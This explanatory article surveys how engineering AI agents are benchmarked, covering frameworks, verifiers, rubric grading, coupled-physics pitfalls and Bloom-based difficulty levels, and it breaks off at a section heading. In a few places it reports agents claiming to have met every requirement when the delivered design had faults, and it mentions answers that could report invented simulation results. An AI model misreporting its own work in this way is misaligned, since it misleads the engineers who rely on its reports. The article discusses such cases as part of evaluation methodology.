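# How engineering AGI agents are evaluated: difficulties, frameworks and the quality of the measurements

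## What is an engineering AGI agent, and what does testing one involve?

An engineering AGI (eAGI) agent is an AI system that can do a broad range of engineering work on physical things, from recalling a formula to delivering a complete design. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI whose abilities are roughly as broad as a person's. An agent is a language model that acts over many steps by using tools, files and software. Since 2025 several groups have published tests for eAGI agents, and these groups differ a good deal in what they count as engineering work and how they mark it.

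Neema, Jha and colleagues (2025), in *On the Evaluation of Engineering Artificial General Intelligence*, define eAGI as a specialised form of AGI that can handle many kinds of problems in the engineering of physical systems and their controllers. A controller is whatever steers a physical system, such as the thermostat that switches a heat pump on and off or the circuit that sets the speed of a drone's four motors. Neema and colleagues leave software engineering to dedicated coding agents, mainly to keep the subject manageable. For example, an eAGI agent would decide how sharply a drone should correct a tilt, and a coding agent would write the code that carries out the correction.

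Neema and colleagues also expect an agent to call a simulator, or a fast machine-learned approximation of one, without having to reproduce its calculations. An engineer who wants to know how air flows over a wing works the same way, setting up the problem in a simulation program and reading the result. They want to automate the thinking around the tools: picking out the few requirements that drive a design, proposing one or more solutions, and working out rough sizes. An agent that gets the right number by running a solver has therefore not cheated, and a test without tools measures only part of the job.

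Within those boundaries, they require five traits. The agent has to recall laws, formulas and design rules. It has to know engineering tools and processes well enough to write valid input for a program, read its output and respect its limits. It has to understand context, so that it recognises what a heat exchanger or a propeller assembly is and what it is for. It has to reason creatively, applying what it knows to unfamiliar systems and balancing conflicting objectives. And it has to work with human engineers in the language of their field.

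Neema and colleagues set no threshold for "broad". One of them, Paul Eremenko, offered two interpretations in a podcast interview, Sequoia Capital's *From Data Centers to Dyson Spheres*. The first is that an agent reaches engineering AGI when it can reflect on its own design process and see where it might have gone wrong, which is the highest of the paper's six levels of ability. The second is that an agent reaches it when it can work on a kind of product that nobody trained it for. An agent could meet either criterion without meeting the other.

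Eremenko, a former chief technology officer of Airbus, runs P-1 AI, and the paper's nine authors all gave the company as their affiliation. P-1 AI came out of stealth in April 2025 with $23 million of funding and a plan to build an eAGI agent, Archie, starting with cooling systems for data centres. Archie joins an engineering team like a remote junior colleague and takes its tasks over Slack or Teams. Brodsky reports in *The age of physical AI* that Archie uses neural networks to approximate simulations in milliseconds. This fits the paper's definition only because the definition treats such an approximation as a tool the agent can call.

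Asked how good Archie was, Eremenko told Sequoia's interviewers that there was no good answer beyond a "vibe test", in which a person tries the system and forms an impression. P-1 AI therefore set out to build "Archie IQ", a set of evaluations for Archie and for human engineers at entry, average and expert level. By July 2026 P-1 AI (2026) was placing Archie at the level of a junior mechanical and electrical engineer, in a funding announcement that gave no test score to support the claim. The framework is worth studying, but it comes from a company whose own product it is meant to evaluate.

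An engineering agent is now as likely to be a general model with the right software around it as a specialised product like Archie. In 2025 Neema and colleagues judged general-purpose language models good at language and code, but weak at tasks that need structured physical modelling and precise constraints. In November 2026 Anthropic's *Claude can design electronic prototypes from start to finish* reported that its general model had designed a speakerphone, a voice-assistant hub and a handheld virtual pet, and that the prototypes worked without any fixes to the circuitry. The same month, OpenAI's *Accelerating engineering for the physical world* presented the company's models working on mechanical, electrical and whole-system design.

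### Analysis and synthesis

Neema and colleagues divide engineering tasks into two main kinds. Analysis starts from a design and predicts how it will perform. Synthesis starts from requirements and looks for a design that meets them.

A bookshelf shows the difference. Take a pine plank that rests on a support at each end and carries an even load of books. The sag in the middle is

δ = 5wL⁴ / (384EI), with I = bh³/12

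where w is the load per metre, L the length, E the stiffness of the timber, b the depth of the shelf from front to back and h its thickness. Suppose the plank is 1.2 metres long, 250 mm deep and 18 mm thick, with a stiffness of 10 gigapascals, and holds 30 kg of books per metre. The formula gives a sag of about 6.5 mm. That is analysis, and anyone who does the sum correctly gets the same answer.

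Now suppose the customer wants a shelf of that length, for those books, that sags no more than 3 mm. Finding a design that meets such a requirement is called synthesis. The designer could use a thicker plank, a stiffer wood, a steel strip under the front edge or a third support in the middle. If everything but the thickness is fixed, the designer can solve the formula for h, but can't get the idea of a third support from it. Most engineering software only calculates the performance of a given design, so the designer has to propose something, compute, and try again.

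Eremenko adds a third operation, which is finding errors and filling gaps in an existing design, and holds that any engineering task reduces to some sequence of the three. This seems a little too simple, because engineers also spend a fair amount of their day working out which of several conflicting drawings is current, and that doesn't obviously fit any of the three operations. Still, the account describes the design work itself well.

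### The software and its files

Engineers do most of this work in specialised programs, and an agent that is to be of use to them has to produce the files those programs read. The main families are:

- Computer-aided design (CAD), for drawing the exact shape of parts and assemblies.
- Computer-aided engineering (CAE), for computing how a design behaves under load, heat or airflow.
- Computer-aided manufacturing (CAM), for turning a shape into instructions for a mill, lathe or other machine.
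- Building information modelling (BIM), for three-dimensional models of buildings in which every wall, pipe and duct carries its own data.
- Electronic design automation (EDA), for designing chips and circuit boards, including the netlist, which records what connects to what.
- SysML, a modelling language for diagrams of a system's requirements, parts and connections.
- Simulink, a program in which engineers build a system and its controller out of linked blocks and run the model to see how it changes over time.

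Unlike the others, a SysML or Simulink model need not contain any geometry. It can describe a drone in enough detail to check its power budget or stability without showing what the drone looks like.

Neema and colleagues wrote most of their sample answers as ordinary text to make them easier to read, but they expect a working agent to deliver files of this sort. Marking a file involves a syntactic check that it is well formed and opens in the intended program, and a semantic check that the design makes engineering sense. The semantic check is needed because a CAD file can open correctly and still contain a shelf that will not hold the books.

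### The parts of a test

A test of an agent has more parts than a written exam because the agent needs a place to work and something to hand in. In *PLE*, Han, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) split a task into an instruction, an environment, a specification of what to deliver, and a grader. A test also needs software to run the agent, and a score. The shelf example can illustrate all six parts.

The task is the brief given to the agent. For example, the agent might have to design a pine shelf 1.2 metres long and 250 mm deep, with a support at each end. The shelf must sag no more than 3 mm under its own weight plus 30 kg of books per metre. It must also be as light as possible, in a thickness that the supplier stocks. The agent must save the design as a STEP file, a standard format for three-dimensional shapes.

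The environment is the computer on which the agent works and everything on it. Here that means a CAD program and a supplier's data sheet, which lists planks of 18, 24, 28 and 32 mm and gives the timber's stiffness and its density, 500 kg per cubic metre. Real tests can involve far more files, with an average of 61 per task in PLE.

The harness is the software around the model. It gives the model the brief, carries out the actions the model chooses, returns the results and stops the run when the agent signals that it has finished or reaches its step limit. It also determines how the agent operates the CAD program. *EngiWorld* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses typed commands and scripts for some tasks, and screenshots with mouse and keyboard for others. Because the harness determines what a model can see and do, a score always measures the model and harness together. Han and colleagues therefore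 ran their models under seven different harnesses.

The agent might open the data sheet, calculate that a 24 mm plank will sag 2.8 mm under the books, draw the plank, save the file and report success. The evaluator should grade the file, which is the artifact, and give no credit for the agent's report of success.

The verifier is a program that opens the artifact and checks it by measuring the plank, looking up the timber and computing the sag. The agent left out the plank's own weight. A 24 mm plank weighs 3.6 kg, and adding that to the weight of the books brings the sag to just over 3 mm, so the shelf fails. A 28 mm plank sags 1.9 mm and passes, so it can serve as the reference design, which shows that the task has a solution.

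But whoever writes the verifier can make the same mistake as the agent. If the verifier had also left out the weight of the plank, the bad shelf would have passed. To catch such mistakes, Gao and colleagues test their verifiers on reference solutions, other valid solutions and deliberately faulty ones before using them to evaluate an agent's work.

Some deliverables are hard to measure. If the brief also required a memo to the customer, the marker would probably have a language model judge it against a rubric, which is a weighted list of criteria. Han and colleagues do this for half of their tasks, with weights such as 10 for a number the job depends on and 1 for a point of presentation. Suppose the shelf memo has three criteria: the correct sag (10), the correct plank (10) and the date (1). A memo with only the sag wrong earns 11 of 21 points, or 52%.

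The shelf task could be scored as pass or fail. Alternatively, the 3 mm limit could act as a gate, a check that a design must pass before it earns any credit for quality. The score could then be the thickness of the lightest acceptable plank divided by the thickness of the agent's plank. The 28 mm plank would score 1 and the 32 mm plank 0.88. The 24 mm plank is the lightest of the three, but it would score 0 because it fails the check. The benchmark's overall result is usually an average over many such tasks. An average of 50% may therefore mean that the agent fully solved half of the tasks or that it earned half credit on every task, and the difference would matter a great deal to an engineering firm.

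### From textbook questions to whole assignments

The earliest tests used hardly any of this apparatus. They gave a model textbook questions and compared its answers with a key. Such tests are still in use, and Han and colleagues count 1,760 textbook-style problems in one of them, EngiBench. In 2025 Neema and colleagues objected that existing benchmarks tested either shallow factual knowledge or rigid problems with fixed outputs. They proposed their six levels, which run from recall to reflection, as a scheme for writing better questions. *Toward Engineering AGI* (2025) introduced EngDesign, in which the model produces a design and a simulation checks whether it works. EngDesign also draws the boundaries of engineering differently, since its nine domains include operating systems, which Neema and colleagues would leave to software engineers.

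In 2026, the tests became more like engineers' daily work. Einsia AI's *Frontier-Engineering Bench* (2026) has 47 tasks in which an agent starts from a workable solution and keeps improving it. EngiWorld has agents use 26 professional applications, sometimes several in one task. PLE (Physical-Engineering's Last Exam) sets whole assignments in electrical, civil, structural and mechanical engineering, of the kind a firm could bill to a client. The newest, *PhysDesignBench* (November 2026), gives agents engineering software but limits their time and the number of simulations they can run, so they have to decide which ideas are worth simulating.

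## Why is broad engineering work hard to test?

In an ordinary test, each question has one right answer, and the marker compares each response with it. This works for calculating the sag of an 18 mm shelf. It works less well for designing the shelf, and it fails for most of the work a firm would want an engineering agent to do.

### Many designs can meet one requirement

*Toward Engineering AGI* gives the example of controlling the temperature of a stirred tank. Infinitely many controllers are valid for this task, so it can't be graded with an answer key.

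Suppose one extra unit of heater signal eventually warms the tank by one degree, and the tank covers about 63% of that rise in the first 10 minutes. Engineers call this a first-order system with a gain of 1 and a time constant of 10 minutes. A proportional controller measures how far the temperature is below the target and multiplies that gap by a number, Kp, to set the heater signal. With the controller running, the time constant falls to 10/(1 + Kp) minutes. The temperature settles below the target by 1/(1 + Kp) of the requested rise.

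The customer wants to raise the temperature by one degree and sets three requirements:

- The temperature must settle within 8 minutes. Counting four time constants as settled, 40/(1 + Kp) can be at most 8, so Kp must be at least 4.
- The final error must be at most 10%, so Kp must be at least 9.
- The heater signal must never exceed 20. The gap is largest at the start, when it is a full degree, so the signal peaks at Kp, and Kp can be at most 20.

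Every Kp from 9 to 20 passes. A marker who accepted only answers within 5% of an answer key's value of 12 would reject about nine tenths of that range.

Widening the key to "9 to 20" would still exclude some correct answers. Another engineer might add an integral term, which keeps adjusting the heater as long as any error remains. With a Kp of 6 and an integral time of 10 minutes, this controller settles in 6.7 minutes, leaves no error and needs a peak signal of only 6, so it meets all three requirements. A marker who looked only at Kp would reject it, so the marker has to check what the controller does to the temperature.

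The same problem arises with much larger designs. *SimuVerity* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had agents build Simulink models from written specifications, then ran the models to see whether they met their requirements. Experts also compared the structure of 95 models, all built by Claude Opus 4.8, with that of the reference models. The models closest to the reference scored somewhat higher, averaging 52 points out of 100 against 42 to 44 for the others. But half of the 24 best models differed from the reference partly or completely, and seven models that followed it closely scored zero.

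### A permitted design can still be a poor one

The customer's three requirements don't settle which Kp is best. A Kp of 20 leaves the smallest error, at 4.8%, and a Kp of 9 is gentlest on the heater. To choose between them, the designer needs a further objective. Suppose that each percentage point of error costs the customer w times as much as each unit of peak signal. The total cost is then

J = 100w/(1 + Kp) + Kp

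which is lowest when 1 + Kp = 10√w. If w is 1, the best Kp is 9. If w is 4, the best Kp is 19. Two customers could write identical requirements and want very different controllers, and each would pay about 26% more with the other's.

Han and colleagues point out that two wire schedules can both satisfy every check in the electrical code while one costs over 20% more to install. A checklist would give both full marks, so about half the tasks in PLE also score cost or performance.

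A design can also meet all the rules and still miss its performance target. In *PhysDesignBench*, GPT-6 Astra produced valid designs for all 16 open-ended tasks, meaning they met rules on matters such as geometry, connections and fabrication. Only two came within 5% of their performance targets.

### The brief leaves things out

The tank problem is still much better defined than a real assignment, because the customer has stated all the requirements. *We're Teaching Problem-Solving All Wrong*, an article in the American Society for Engineering Education's magazine *ASEE Prism*, argues that textbook-style problems make many decisions for the student by specifying the goal, the information needed and even the concepts that apply. On assessments that required such decisions, graduating students at top universities scored 40 to 70% of what practising engineers scored.

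*Everyday Problem Solving in Engineering* (Jonassen, Strobel and Lee, 2005) studied practising engineers' accounts of workplace problems. These problems had conflicting goals, unexpected complications and non-engineering measures of success. They also contained many smaller, well-structured problems. An exam can therefore cover most of these smaller problems without testing the ability to work out which ones need solving.

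Morozov, Kilgore and Atman (2007), in *Breadth in Design Problem Scoping*, show how much an expert adds to a short brief. They told four engineers, each with at least 22 years of experience, that the Mississippi had caused massive floods, and asked what factors they would consider in designing a retaining wall system. The engineers thought aloud for up to half an hour and each raised between 20 and 118 distinct points. They talked about existing flood defences, alternative designs, costs, priorities and history.

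It would be hard to turn these answers into a marking scheme. The systems engineer raised 118 points and the civil engineer 29, but this doesn't mean the systems engineer is four times better at designing flood walls. A broad answer isn't a reliable sign of expertise either. When 124 first-year students wrote lists for the same problem, they devoted a larger share of their points to nature and society than the experts did, and a smaller share to technical and practical matters. Even sorting the experts' points into categories was difficult, and the coders agreed on only 72% of them before discussing their differences.

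Evaluators who state every requirement do part of the engineer's work, which is gathering information. Experts excel at this. Atman (2018) reports that they gathered more information than students, in more categories. But if evaluators leave requirements out, they may penalise an agent for making a reasonable assumption.

The EngDesign team chose to state every detail in its tasks. A language model looked for missing or unclear details in the drafts, and the contributors then added or clarified them. Han and colleagues name the governing documents in many of their briefs but leave the agent to find which requirements in those documents apply. This seems the better compromise, because the agent has to search but the grader still has something definite to check. Neither approach tests whether an agent knows when to ask the client for clarification.

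### Coupled physics and imperfect simulators

The design of physical systems is also hard to test with the usual separate questions on each topic, because the parts of a system affect one another. One PhysDesignBench task calls for a chip that sorts light of different wavelengths into four channels, using small optical rings tuned by electrical heaters. Heat from one ring leaks into its neighbours, so a change that improves one channel can disturb the next. An agent could answer an optics question and a heating question correctly and still design a chip that doesn't work.

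Gemini 4 Argon made a similar mistake on another chip. It worked out the effect of heating in isolation and called the result exact, although the evaluator's simulation had 30 heat sources that all affected one another. The design failed earlier checks, so it is unknown how much this mistake affected the design's final performance.

To catch such errors, evaluators have to simulate the whole system, and every simulator leaves something out. The tank model, for instance, assumes that the thermometer responds at once. If the warmed water takes a minute to reach the thermometer, the controller keeps heating for a minute after it should have stopped. Any Kp above about 16 then makes the loop unstable, and the temperature swings further and further past the target until the heater reaches its limits. All of these controllers would pass in a simulation without the delay.

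Optimisation can make this worse. An agent told to minimise the error would choose a Kp of 20, the permitted value at which the missing delay does the most harm. More generally, optimising against a simulator tends to push a design to the edge of what the requirements allow, where a small omission in the model can have a large effect.

Neema and colleagues describe a hypothetical engineer who chooses a motor and propeller for a small drone from the manufacturer's performance charts. In flight tests at high altitude, the drone barely takes off because the charts were made for air at sea level. At a given propeller speed, thrust is proportional to air density, which falls from 1.225 kg per cubic metre at sea level to about 0.9 at 3,000 metres, so the drone loses roughly 27% of its thrust. A simulator that used the same charts would have been accurate at sea level but would not have revealed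 the problem.

Manufacturing adds another source of error, because no factory makes a part exactly as drawn. Some PhysDesignBench tasks allow for this by simulating a design under as many as 12 combinations of fabrication conditions, but this covers only the variations that the task's designers anticipated. *PhysDesignBench* warns that a design that passes may still be difficult to make, or may behave differently in an experiment.

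None of the benchmarks discussed here involves building the agents' designs, so their scores don't measure how often a passing design would fail as a physical object. Anthropic's three working prototypes are encouraging, but a failure rate can't be estimated from three products that the company chose to publicise.

### A file can look right and be useless

A marker can also go wrong by judging a design from a picture of it. Gao and colleagues note that a model may look correct but be unusable because its geometry is non-manifold. For example, three faces may meet along a single edge, so the surface no longer separates the inside of the part from the outside. An image may not show this, and it can't confirm that a hole has exactly the right depth or angle.

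Other faults appear only when someone tries to use the file. In one EngiWorld run, a drawing lost its scale when it was transferred to the next program. In another, a table of circuit-board parameters had the wrong column name, so the next program couldn't use it. One agent gave a mounting hole a role that didn't match the circuit board and still reported that it had met all the requirements.

Across all the systems that Zhang and colleagues tested, 69% of attempts produced a Simulink model that ran. Only 48% also passed a basic engineering check, which required the necessary functions to be present, the signals to be connected and the model to produce valid results. About three in ten of the models that ran therefore failed the check.

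A model can also perform well but be hard for a human engineer to check or modify. The best agent produced 31 models that scored at least 70, and experts found that eight of them had severely disordered layouts.

### Real project files are private

The most realistic test would give the agent files from a real project, but those files usually belong to a client. Han and colleagues used no confidential material. Engineers wrote the project files from scratch for 44 of their 85 tasks, and the other 41 use openly licensed or newly generated documents.

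Writing and checking test tasks is expensive. Han and colleagues paid engineers an average of $4,663 for each task the engineers wrote themselves, and $3,157 for checking and toughening each of the others. The 85 tasks cost about $335,000 in total, not including the cost of running agents on them.

The engineers included outdated drawings and irrelevant sheets so that the agent would have to work out which document applied. This is a sensible way to imitate a real project, but the invented project may still be tidier than a real one, because its creators know which mistakes it contains. On a real project, the engineer may be the first to discover that two drawings disagree.

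### One fault can spoil the whole design

An engineering design can meet most of its constraints and still be unusable. In the design work in PLE, the items Claude Opus 5.5 delivered met 91% of their constraints on average, but only 41% of the items met every hard constraint, meaning every requirement of safety or feasibility. A firm would have had to correct the rest before using them.

Small failure rates add up quickly when a design must meet many requirements. If a design has 20 independent requirements and the agent has a 95% chance of meeting each one, it will meet all 20 just 36% of the time. The average score across individual requirements would still be 95%, which hides that most of the designs are unacceptable.

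Partial credit helps researchers compare weak models and see progress. EngDesign, for example, might give 20 points out of 100 to a controller that is stable but meets only some of its performance requirements. A firm deciding whether to use the design needs to know whether it meets every hard constraint, so a benchmark should report that as well as the partial score. Evaluators also have to decide in advance which constraints are hard, because some errors, such as a missing date on a memo, don't make a building unsafe.

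### There are too many kinds of task

Even a perfect test of one design would cover little of engineering as a whole. Neema and colleagues propose labels for sorting test questions. Their examples include five types of system, three scales from component to whole system, five branches of engineering science and six levels of ability. That makes 450 combinations. Separating steady from changing conditions, and linear from nonlinear models, raises the number to 1,800. Some combinations make no sense, but the lists are only examples and leave out most industries.

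Creating one task for every combination would cost about $7 million at the average rate Han and colleagues paid. Running the tests also costs money, so Gao and colleagues ran their models on only 306 of the 1,301 tasks they wrote.

Success on one engineering task may not reliably predict success on similar ones, so evaluators may need to test more of them. In PhysDesignBench, GPT-6.1 Sol did much better than Claude Opus 5.5 on a four-channel version of the light-sorting chip, but Opus did better on the eight-channel version. These were single runs, so chance may explain part of the reversal, but it is still a reason to be careful about generalising even between similar tasks.

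The choice of tasks also affects the average. EngDesign has 18 tasks on control and five on analogue circuits, so control counts more than three times as much in the overall result. *Toward Engineering AGI* explains that this uneven mix partly reflects the expertise of the benchmark's contributors. Gao and colleagues drew four or five tasks from almost every combination of software, task type and interface, which gives those combinations similar weight. Neither method weights tasks by how often engineers do them, so neither average estimates the share of an engineer's work that an agent could take over.

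### What evaluators have to do

Each difficulty calls for a different change to the ordinary test:

| Difficulty | What evaluators have to do |
|---|---|
| Many valid designs | Check how a design performs, whatever its structure |
| Permitted but poor designs | State an objective, such as cost, and score compliant designs on it |
| Unstated requirements | Put them in documents that the agent can find, and accept reasonable assumptions that it declares |
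| Coupled physics and imperfect simulators | Simulate the whole system under varied conditions, and build some of the designs that pass |
| Files that look right but are unusable | Open each file in the program that the next engineer would use, and measure what it contains |
| Private project documents | Have engineers write realistic substitutes, including contradictions and outdated versions |
| One fault that spoils a design | Name the hard constraints in advance, and give no credit for quality if a design breaks one |
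| Too many kinds of task | Decide what work the score should represent, sample from all of it, and claim nothing about the rest |

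## Can engineering ability be tested level by level?

Because engineering tasks vary so much, evaluators can sort them by the kind of thinking they require and test each kind separately. A firm might then learn that an agent recalls formulas reliably but can't find the fault in a design, which a single average score wouldn't show. Neema and colleagues propose six levels, adapted from Bloom's taxonomy, a scheme that teachers use to classify what they want students to learn.

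### From Bloom's taxonomy to six engineering levels

Benjamin Bloom and his colleagues published the taxonomy in 1956 with six categories: knowledge, comprehension, application, analysis, synthesis and evaluation. They ordered the categories so that each builds on the ones before it. A revision in 2001 renamed the categories as verbs and swapped the last two, giving remember, understand, apply, analyze, evaluate and create.

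*Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026) explains that in the revised taxonomy, applying means carrying out a procedure, while analyzing means breaking something into parts and determining how they fit together. An engineer applies the shelf formula by putting numbers into it, and analyzes when working out why a finished shelf sags more than the formula predicts.

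Neema and colleagues use the newer verbs but keep the older order for the top two levels. Their fifth level is creating a design, and their sixth is judgement, which they call Reflect. They rejected the Dreyfus model, which describes a person's progress from novice to expert in five stages, because an assessor would have to judge an agent's behaviour over a long period. Bloom's categories describe tasks, so evaluators can turn them into questions.

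Each level is rated on three dimensions of difficulty. Direction is forward for analysis and inverse for synthesis. Behaviour is whether the problem concerns only static features, such as a structure, or also how the system changes over time. Scope is whether the problem is closed-world, with known options and requirements, or open-world, where the agent must decide what matters. For example, an engineer who realises that a change of material calls for a vibration analysis nobody requested is working in an open world.

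| Level | Typical task | Direction | Behaviour | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Remember | Recall a formula, a component's properties or a standard | Forward | Not applicable | Closed |
| 2. Understand | Identify the parts of a design and explain what they do | Forward | Static | Closed |
| 3. Apply | Predict performance, swap a component, run a solver or simulator | Forward | Static and dynamic | Closed |
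| 4. Analyze | Complete a partial design, find errors and propose fixes | Forward, partly inverse | Static and dynamic | Closed |
| 5. Create | Produce a design from requirements, or adapt one to new requirements | Forward and inverse | Static and dynamic | Semi-open |
| 6. Reflect | Critique a design, recognise the limits of one's own methods, derive general principles | Both directions | Static and dynamic | Open |

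"Semi-open" means the agent knows the requirements and can choose from many designs, within limits such as having to reuse existing parts. At Level 6, even the requirements may be incomplete or contradictory.

### How tags and a template produce a question

The levels don't specify any subject matter, so Neema and colleagues attach tags to each question:

- System type is the kind of product, such as a drone, an air-conditioning system, a spacecraft or a battery pack.
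- Design scope is the size of the thing under study: a component, a subsystem or a whole system. (Confusingly, the paper uses the same term for the open-world and closed-world dimension.)
- Domain is the branch of engineering science, such as heat, electricity, control, structures or airflow.
- Modelling requirement is the kind of calculation involved: steady-state or transient (changing over time), linear or nonlinear, and with one kind of physics or several coupled together.
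- Applicable standards are the rules the design must follow, such as ASME's rules for pressure vessels or UL's for electrical fire safety.

An evaluator can use the tags to request, for example, ten transient thermal problems for air-conditioning subsystems, or to balance a test between linear and nonlinear cases. The paper's question templates are sentences with gaps, such as "Given ___, what happens if ___", which a language model can fill to suit the chosen system, level and task.

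Suppose the tags are air conditioning, subsystem, thermal, transient and linear, the level is Apply, and the task is to predict the effect of a failure. The template could produce a question about a server room at 24 °C, where the computers give off 20 kW of heat and the air and equipment absorb 4 megajoules for each degree they warm. The agent has to predict what happens if the cooling stops for 10 minutes. In that time the computers release 12 megajoules. If none of it escapes through the walls, the room warms by 3 degrees, to 27 °C.

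The evaluator can use the same room for questions at higher levels. For Level 4, the evaluator could report that the room actually reached 30 °C and ask the agent to find out why. The computers might be giving off 40 kW, or the equipment might be warming too slowly to absorb its share of the heat. For Level 5, the agent could design a backup that keeps the room at or below 30 °C for half an hour, when it would otherwise reach 33 °C. Shutting down a third of the computers would be enough, as would a tank of about 290 litres of cold water that warms by 10 degrees as it absorbs the excess heat. For Level 6, the evaluator could say that the backup passed in simulation but the computers by the door overheated, and ask which assumption was wrong. The answer is that the calculation assumed the same temperature throughout the room.

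Making sure that the answers are right is much harder than writing such questions. *EngTrace* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025) uses 150 templates, each a piece of code that picks realistic values, writes the question and calculates the answer along with every intermediate quantity. One error in the code would therefore spoil every question it produced. Three language models screened the templates and passed 147, but in the first round of human review a majority of the experts rejected 15 of those. The experts unanimously approved all 150 only after six rounds.

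Gull and colleagues also limit themselves to exam-style problems, because the code must be able to compute the whole solution. So they have shown that templates can work for roughly the first three eAGI levels, but producing trustworthy Create and Reflect questions in bulk also requires a way to recognise good answers that nobody wrote down in advance.

### Coverage, completeness and sufficiency

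Neema and colleagues want a test built this way to have three qualities. Coverage means the questions span the range of engineering fields, systems, physical effects and models. Completeness means they test all six levels in a variety of contexts. Sufficiency means each question is realistic, with the constraints, physics and standards an engineer would face at work.

A test could be "sufficient" in this sense with only one realistic question for each of the six levels, although the scores would then depend heavily on which questions the evaluator chose. The paper doesn't specify how many questions each combination of level and tags would need, or how to measure whether a test's coverage is adequate. The 21 questions with expected answers in its appendix are all about drone propulsion. The framework is therefore better suited to finding gaps in a test than to proving there are none.

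### Who marks the answers

The marking method depends on the level. Questions at Levels 1 to 3 usually have a definite answer, such as the server room's 27 °C, so a program can mark them with lookup tables, algebra software or a simulation.

At Level 4, more than one diagnosis may be reasonable. Neema and colleagues suggest making the proposed repair in a simulated system and checking whether the fault disappears. This works if the evaluators planted the fault, but it is less reliable for faults found in the field. A simulation of the server room reaches 30 °C if the computers produce twice as much heat, and also if the equipment absorbs half as much, so it would support either diagnosis even if only one is true of the real room.

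At Level 5, a program checks that the design meets its constraints and that the components suit one another, and gives partial credit where they mostly do. It can also compare the design with reference solutions. One design is clearly better than another, or "Pareto-dominates" it, if it is at least as good on every objective, such as cost and noise, and better on at least one.

Human experts usually have to judge Level 6 answers. A language model can help if the evaluators give it a list of the gaps that a good answer should mention. For the server room, the list would include the single temperature. An agent that spotted an equally real flaw missing from the list would get credit only if the model recognised it.

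Neema and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in this scheme. Marking at Levels 5 and 6 still requires expert judgement, and in 2025 nobody had shown that language models could replace it for engineering agents. Experts and programs have no common way to represent an opinion such as "this design is better because it is easier to maintain". Systems with strongly nonlinear behaviour need more accurate simulation than a quick automatic check provides. A marker often can't tell whether a good answer came from sound reasoning or from a rule of thumb that happened to work.

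Gull and colleagues have since found evidence that this last problem is serious even for exam questions. They planted 60 misstated rules in solutions with correct final answers. Their automatic checks caught none, and four language-model judges labelled at most about a third as errors. If judges miss a misstated rule in a short calculation, they will probably miss subtler mistakes in a critique of a whole design.

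The paper on the six levels reports no results for any model, so it can't show whether agents do worse as the levels rise.

### EngiBench: a test with three levels

Engineering does have a test with levels and results. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EngiBench*, sorted 1,760 problems into three levels that they describe as consistent with Bloom's taxonomy. (An unrelated engineering benchmark has the same name.)

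Level 1 problems need one formula. For example, a drone that draws 200 W for 30 minutes uses 360,000 joules. Level 2 problems need several steps. In one, a drone flies 6 km at 30 km/h, drawing 180 W on the flat half and 20% more on the uphill half. The model has to work out whether an 8,000 mAh, 11.1 V battery will last the trip. It will, because the trip takes 12 minutes and uses 39.6 watt-hours, and the battery holds 88.8 watt-hours.

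Level 3 consists of 43 open-ended problems from mathematical modelling contests. One involves allocating pens on a sheep farm when the number of pregnancies and the size of litters are uncertain. Markers score each answer out of 10 on up to four abilities: picking out relevant information, reasoning with specialist knowledge, balancing objectives and handling uncertainty.

Zhou and colleagues also rewrote the Level 1 and 2 problems in three ways. A "perturbed" version changes the wording, the numbers or both, to catch models that have memorised the original. A "knowledge-enhanced" version supplies the relevant formulas and constants. A "math abstraction" removes the engineering and leaves the mathematics. The averages for the 16 models they tested were:

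| Version | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.9% | 66.6% |
| Perturbed | 81.5% | 61.6% |
| Knowledge-enhanced | 85.5% | 68.6% |
| Math abstraction | 89.4% | 79.2% |

On Level 3 the models averaged 5.4 out of 10. GPT-4.1 did best with 7.1, and the human experts scored 8.7.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that models get worse as engineering problems demand higher-level thinking. The figures are consistent with that, but also with simpler explanations. The main difference between Levels 1 and 2 is the number of steps. A model that gets each step right 82.9% of the time will get two independent steps right about 69% of the time, which is close to the Level 2 average. So models may do worse at Level 2 just because they have more chances to make a mistake, not because the problems require a new kind of thinking.

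The fall from Level 2 to Level 3 is even harder to interpret, because the scale changes from the share of correct answers to points on a rubric. The first two levels have no human scores, so it is also unclear whether people find the problems progressively harder. The "expert" results on Level 3 come from award-winning contest entries for the original problems and from top students for the reworded ones. This is a high standard, but not that of a typical practising engineer.

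Some of the five-point fall on perturbed Level 2 problems may come from harder questions. Zhou and colleagues treat the fall as a sign that models rely on familiar patterns, but their instructions to the language model that rewrote the problems included "Make the answer as difficult as possible".

The mathematical versions remove the work of setting up the problem as well as the context. In one original problem, a platform 2 metres wide sinks 1 cm under a 60 kg load, and the task is to estimate its length. Solving it requires knowing that the extra water the platform displaces weighs as much as the load. The mathematical version gives only the calculation, 60 / (2 × 0.01 × 1000). Almost 80% of Level 2 answers were right in this form, which suggests, as Zhou and colleagues argue, that arithmetic was a smaller obstacle than setting up the problem, but doesn't show that engineering language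 itself caused the errors.

The marking of Level 3 seems fairly consistent. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the answers, and human reviewers then adjusted the scores. Both models were also tested, which might have biased the scores in their favour, but people marking without the models gave GPT-4.1 a slightly higher score than the two models did. A bigger weakness is that the markers read each answer without running the calculations it describes. An answer that proposes a good simulation and reports invented results could score well. *EngiAgent* (2026), which uses the same four abilities, also reports how many of the solutions are feasible.

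Llama 4's results are the best evidence that the levels measure different things. It did well on the first two levels but had the second-lowest score of the 16 models on Level 3. On one problem, it got no points for balancing objectives because it left out the trade-offs, while GPT-4.1 got 7.5. A test with only structured questions would have badly overrated Llama 4.

GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored above 80% on Level 2 of EngiBench, so its structured questions were already becoming easy for the best models it tested. Gull and colleagues tested models from 2026 and found that exam-style levels now barely separate the best models. Their experts graded templates as Easy, Intermediate or Advanced by the concepts, mathematics and number of steps required. The five best models scored between 0.94 and 0.98 out of 1 even on the Advanced templates.

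The models differed more when Gull and colleagues gave each one 15 versions of every problem. The share of problems for which a model got all 15 versions right ranged from 31% to 90%. For an engineer who has to rely on the answers, knowing how consistently a model succeeds is more useful than knowing the highest level it sometimes reaches.

### Do Bloom's levels form a true order?

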